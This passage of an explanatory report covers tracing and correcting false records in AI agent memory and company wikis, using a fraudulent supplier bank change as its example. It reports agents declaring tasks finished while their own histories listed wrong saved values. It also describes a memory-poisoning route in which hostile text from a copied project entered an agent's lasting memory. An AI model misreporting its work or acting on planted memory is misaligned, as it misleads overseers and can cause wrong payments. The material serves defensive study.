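| Other lines on Alder's page | The contract, the payment system and other sources | Release them from quarantine |
| List of suppliers with approved bank details | Pages about several suppliers | Remove Alder and keep the suppliers whose approvals have their own evidence |
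| Meeting summary | A manager who read the wiki page aloud | Add a correction, since the manager did say it |
| Supervisor's confirmation | The wiki page | Revoke it |
| Record of the payment | A real transfer | Keep it, mark it as disputed and try to recover the money |

Finding the copies is the least certain step. If agents record each derivation link 90% of the time, the chance of reaching a record four links away is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Searching for the account number would find some of the missed copies, but not the meeting summary, which doesn't contain the number. To find that, someone would have to ask who had read the page.

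Rechecking requires knowing how a record's sources work together. AI researchers addressed this in the 1970s with truth maintenance systems, programs that store the reasons for each conclusion. Let J be a set of records that are jointly enough to support a conclusion, and let W be the set of withdrawn records. The conclusion stands if it has at least one such set for which

J ∩ W = ∅

Whether an approval survives the withdrawal of a supporting record depends on which records it required. Suppose finance accepts a supplier's new bank account if either the bank or the supplier's director confirms it. If the director's confirmation is withdrawn, the approval still stands because the bank's remains. If finance requires both confirmations, the approval no longer stands. An ordinary derivation link records that the approval was based on the confirmations, but not which rule applies, so a person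 may have to decide whether the approval stands.

### Marking records that depend on an old one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the same idea to an agent's memory. Their system marks each memory as active, superseded, needing verification or historical. Active memories can support current decisions, while superseded ones have a newer replacement. A memory needs verification when something it depends on has changed. Historical memories are mainly used to answer questions about the past.

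Suppose an agent has planned a hotel stay and learns that the hotel is sold out. The system marks the old memory about the hotel as superseded, then follows its dependency links. It marks a claim that the memory supported as needing verification, and a decision that used the claim as historical. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old one stays active. The system keeps the original text throughout.

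The researchers tested this on 100 invented cases, each with six old memories and one new piece of evidence. They asked three questions about each case: one about the present, one based on the wrong assumption that the old fact still held, and one about the past. The table gives the share of correct answers for PACMI and three of the five systems they compared with it.

| System | Present | False assumption | Past | All |
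|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model overwrites old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Linked notes without validity states | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Overwriting did the most harm. It destroyed the earlier facts, so the agent could no longer answer most questions about the past. An investigator who asks what Alder's page contained on the day of the payment would have the same problem.

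The test gives weaker support for following the links. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Most of the benefit came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Removing that check raised the errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. The check was also the main source of PACMI's extra model calls, which totaled 400 over the whole test, compared with 100 for the next highest systems.

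Each case had only six memories, so the agent usually saw the new evidence even without links. Links might help more in a large wiki. But the researchers supplied all the correct links, and every case had the same simple chain. A company would have to build its own links and would miss some. Following links would still be worthwhile for Alder even if it never improved an answer, because the company also needs to find the confirmation and the payment.

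### Leaving the error visible

Removing an error from the record can mislead the next agent if the error's effects remain. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled study, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through planning tasks, at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 different versions of the agent's history and had them continue the task. The saved value stayed wrong in every version.

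| Version of the history | Next few unfinished items that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| With an added note that contained no useful information | 51% |
| With an added note that named the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% |
| Altered to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions contained the same correct value, but only the truthful note helped. The altered history may have made the item look finished, so the next agent didn't return to it. The researchers couldn't confirm this explanation because the two versions also differed in who seemed to be speaking and whether the old error stayed visible. The note mostly helped with the item it named, and somebody had to know the correct value to write the note.

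A second experiment varied both what the history reported about a database change and whether the change had really happened. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| History reports | Change had not happened | Change had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points. In tasks where the change added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs when the history falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success. An agent wrongly told that a payment had failed might likewise pay twice.

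The researchers staged these edits and didn't test any real system for summarizing or repairing histories. But histories can be wrong even when nobody edits them. In the runs that the planning tasks came from, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that the agent's own history listed as saved.

In the Alder case, someone might restore the old account number on the wiki page while the payment system still has a transfer scheduled to the new account. If the page showed only the old number, the next agent would have no reason to look for the transfer. A better correction would add that the page was wrong from November 16 and that the scheduled transfer still needs to be canceled.

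Corrections must also reach people who read a copy. The medical journal *Chest* published a trial of omega-3 supplements for chronic lung disease in 2005 and retracted it in 2008 because the data were false. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues reported that 107 of 112 later papers citing the trial didn't mention the retraction. They partly blamed how digital libraries display retractions. An author who has saved a copy of a paper, or who takes the result from someone else's article, may never see the notice. Company software can avoid this problem by checking the status of a record's sources each time an agent retrieves the record, if the record links to them.

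### Advice from OWASP and public archives

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists memory and context poisoning among the ten most critical risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), by a co-lead of that entry, describes a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code. If a user copied a software project and approved an installation, hostile text could enter the agent's lasting memory and influence other projects. Anthropic stopped placing users' memories in the system prompt, which lowered the memories' authority. That change closed one route, but by itself it wouldn't remove text that an attacker had already planted.

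Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's guidelines, which include several measures for approving and withdrawing records. These are recommendations, with no measured effects reported.

| OWASP's advice | Effect on the Alder case | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Don't automatically save an agent's own output as trusted memory | The wiki page would stay untrusted until someone endorsed it | Staff have to endorse useful pages |
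| Let unverified memory expire | The CRM note would eventually disappear | Accurate notes disappear too, and an invoice may fall due first |
| Keep snapshots and support rollback and quarantine | Staff could restore the page from before the email | Rollback also removes correct changes made since then |
| Require two factors for high-impact memory, such as a provenance score and a human-verified tag | The payment agent would need both before relying on the page | The tag may be no better than a "reviewed" tick |

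Public archives are concerned instead with preserving evidence of what an agency did. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports on new US rules, the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, whether AI material is a federal record depends on how an agency uses it. An AI summary of a meeting is likely to be a federal record if staff circulate it or treat it as the official account, but notes that one employee keeps as a reminder probably aren't. A summary can therefore become a federal record before anyone has checked it. The agency must then preserve the summary, but its status as a record doesn't show that it is accurate.

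Other public bodies do address accuracy. NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* requires AI-generated content in public offices to be accurate and complete. The Government of Western Australia (2026) calls for documenting who is responsible for checking records, so staff would at least know whose job it was to question Alder's note. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* recommends that archivists review every AI-written description of archive material and treat it as a "non-authoritative" suggestion.

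The New Zealand Government gives the example of a team that sends out AI meeting summaries for review before storing them. Attendees can easily correct a misheard remark, but they would probably approve "Finance has signed off on Alder's account change" because they heard the manager say it. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that such a summary may be the only record left when a dispute arises months or years later, which makes it hard to disprove. It recommends automatically labeling raw transcripts as AI-generated drafts.

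Disposal rules affect whether a later withdrawal can succeed. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep based on risk. The US guidance lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. Early disposal saves storage and limits the private information on file. But if a company deleted Alder's CRM note once the wiki agent had copied it, an investigator could no longer follow the links from the wiki page back to the clerk's email. A company that expects to withdraw claims should keep such notes at least as long as anyone can act on the pages made from them.
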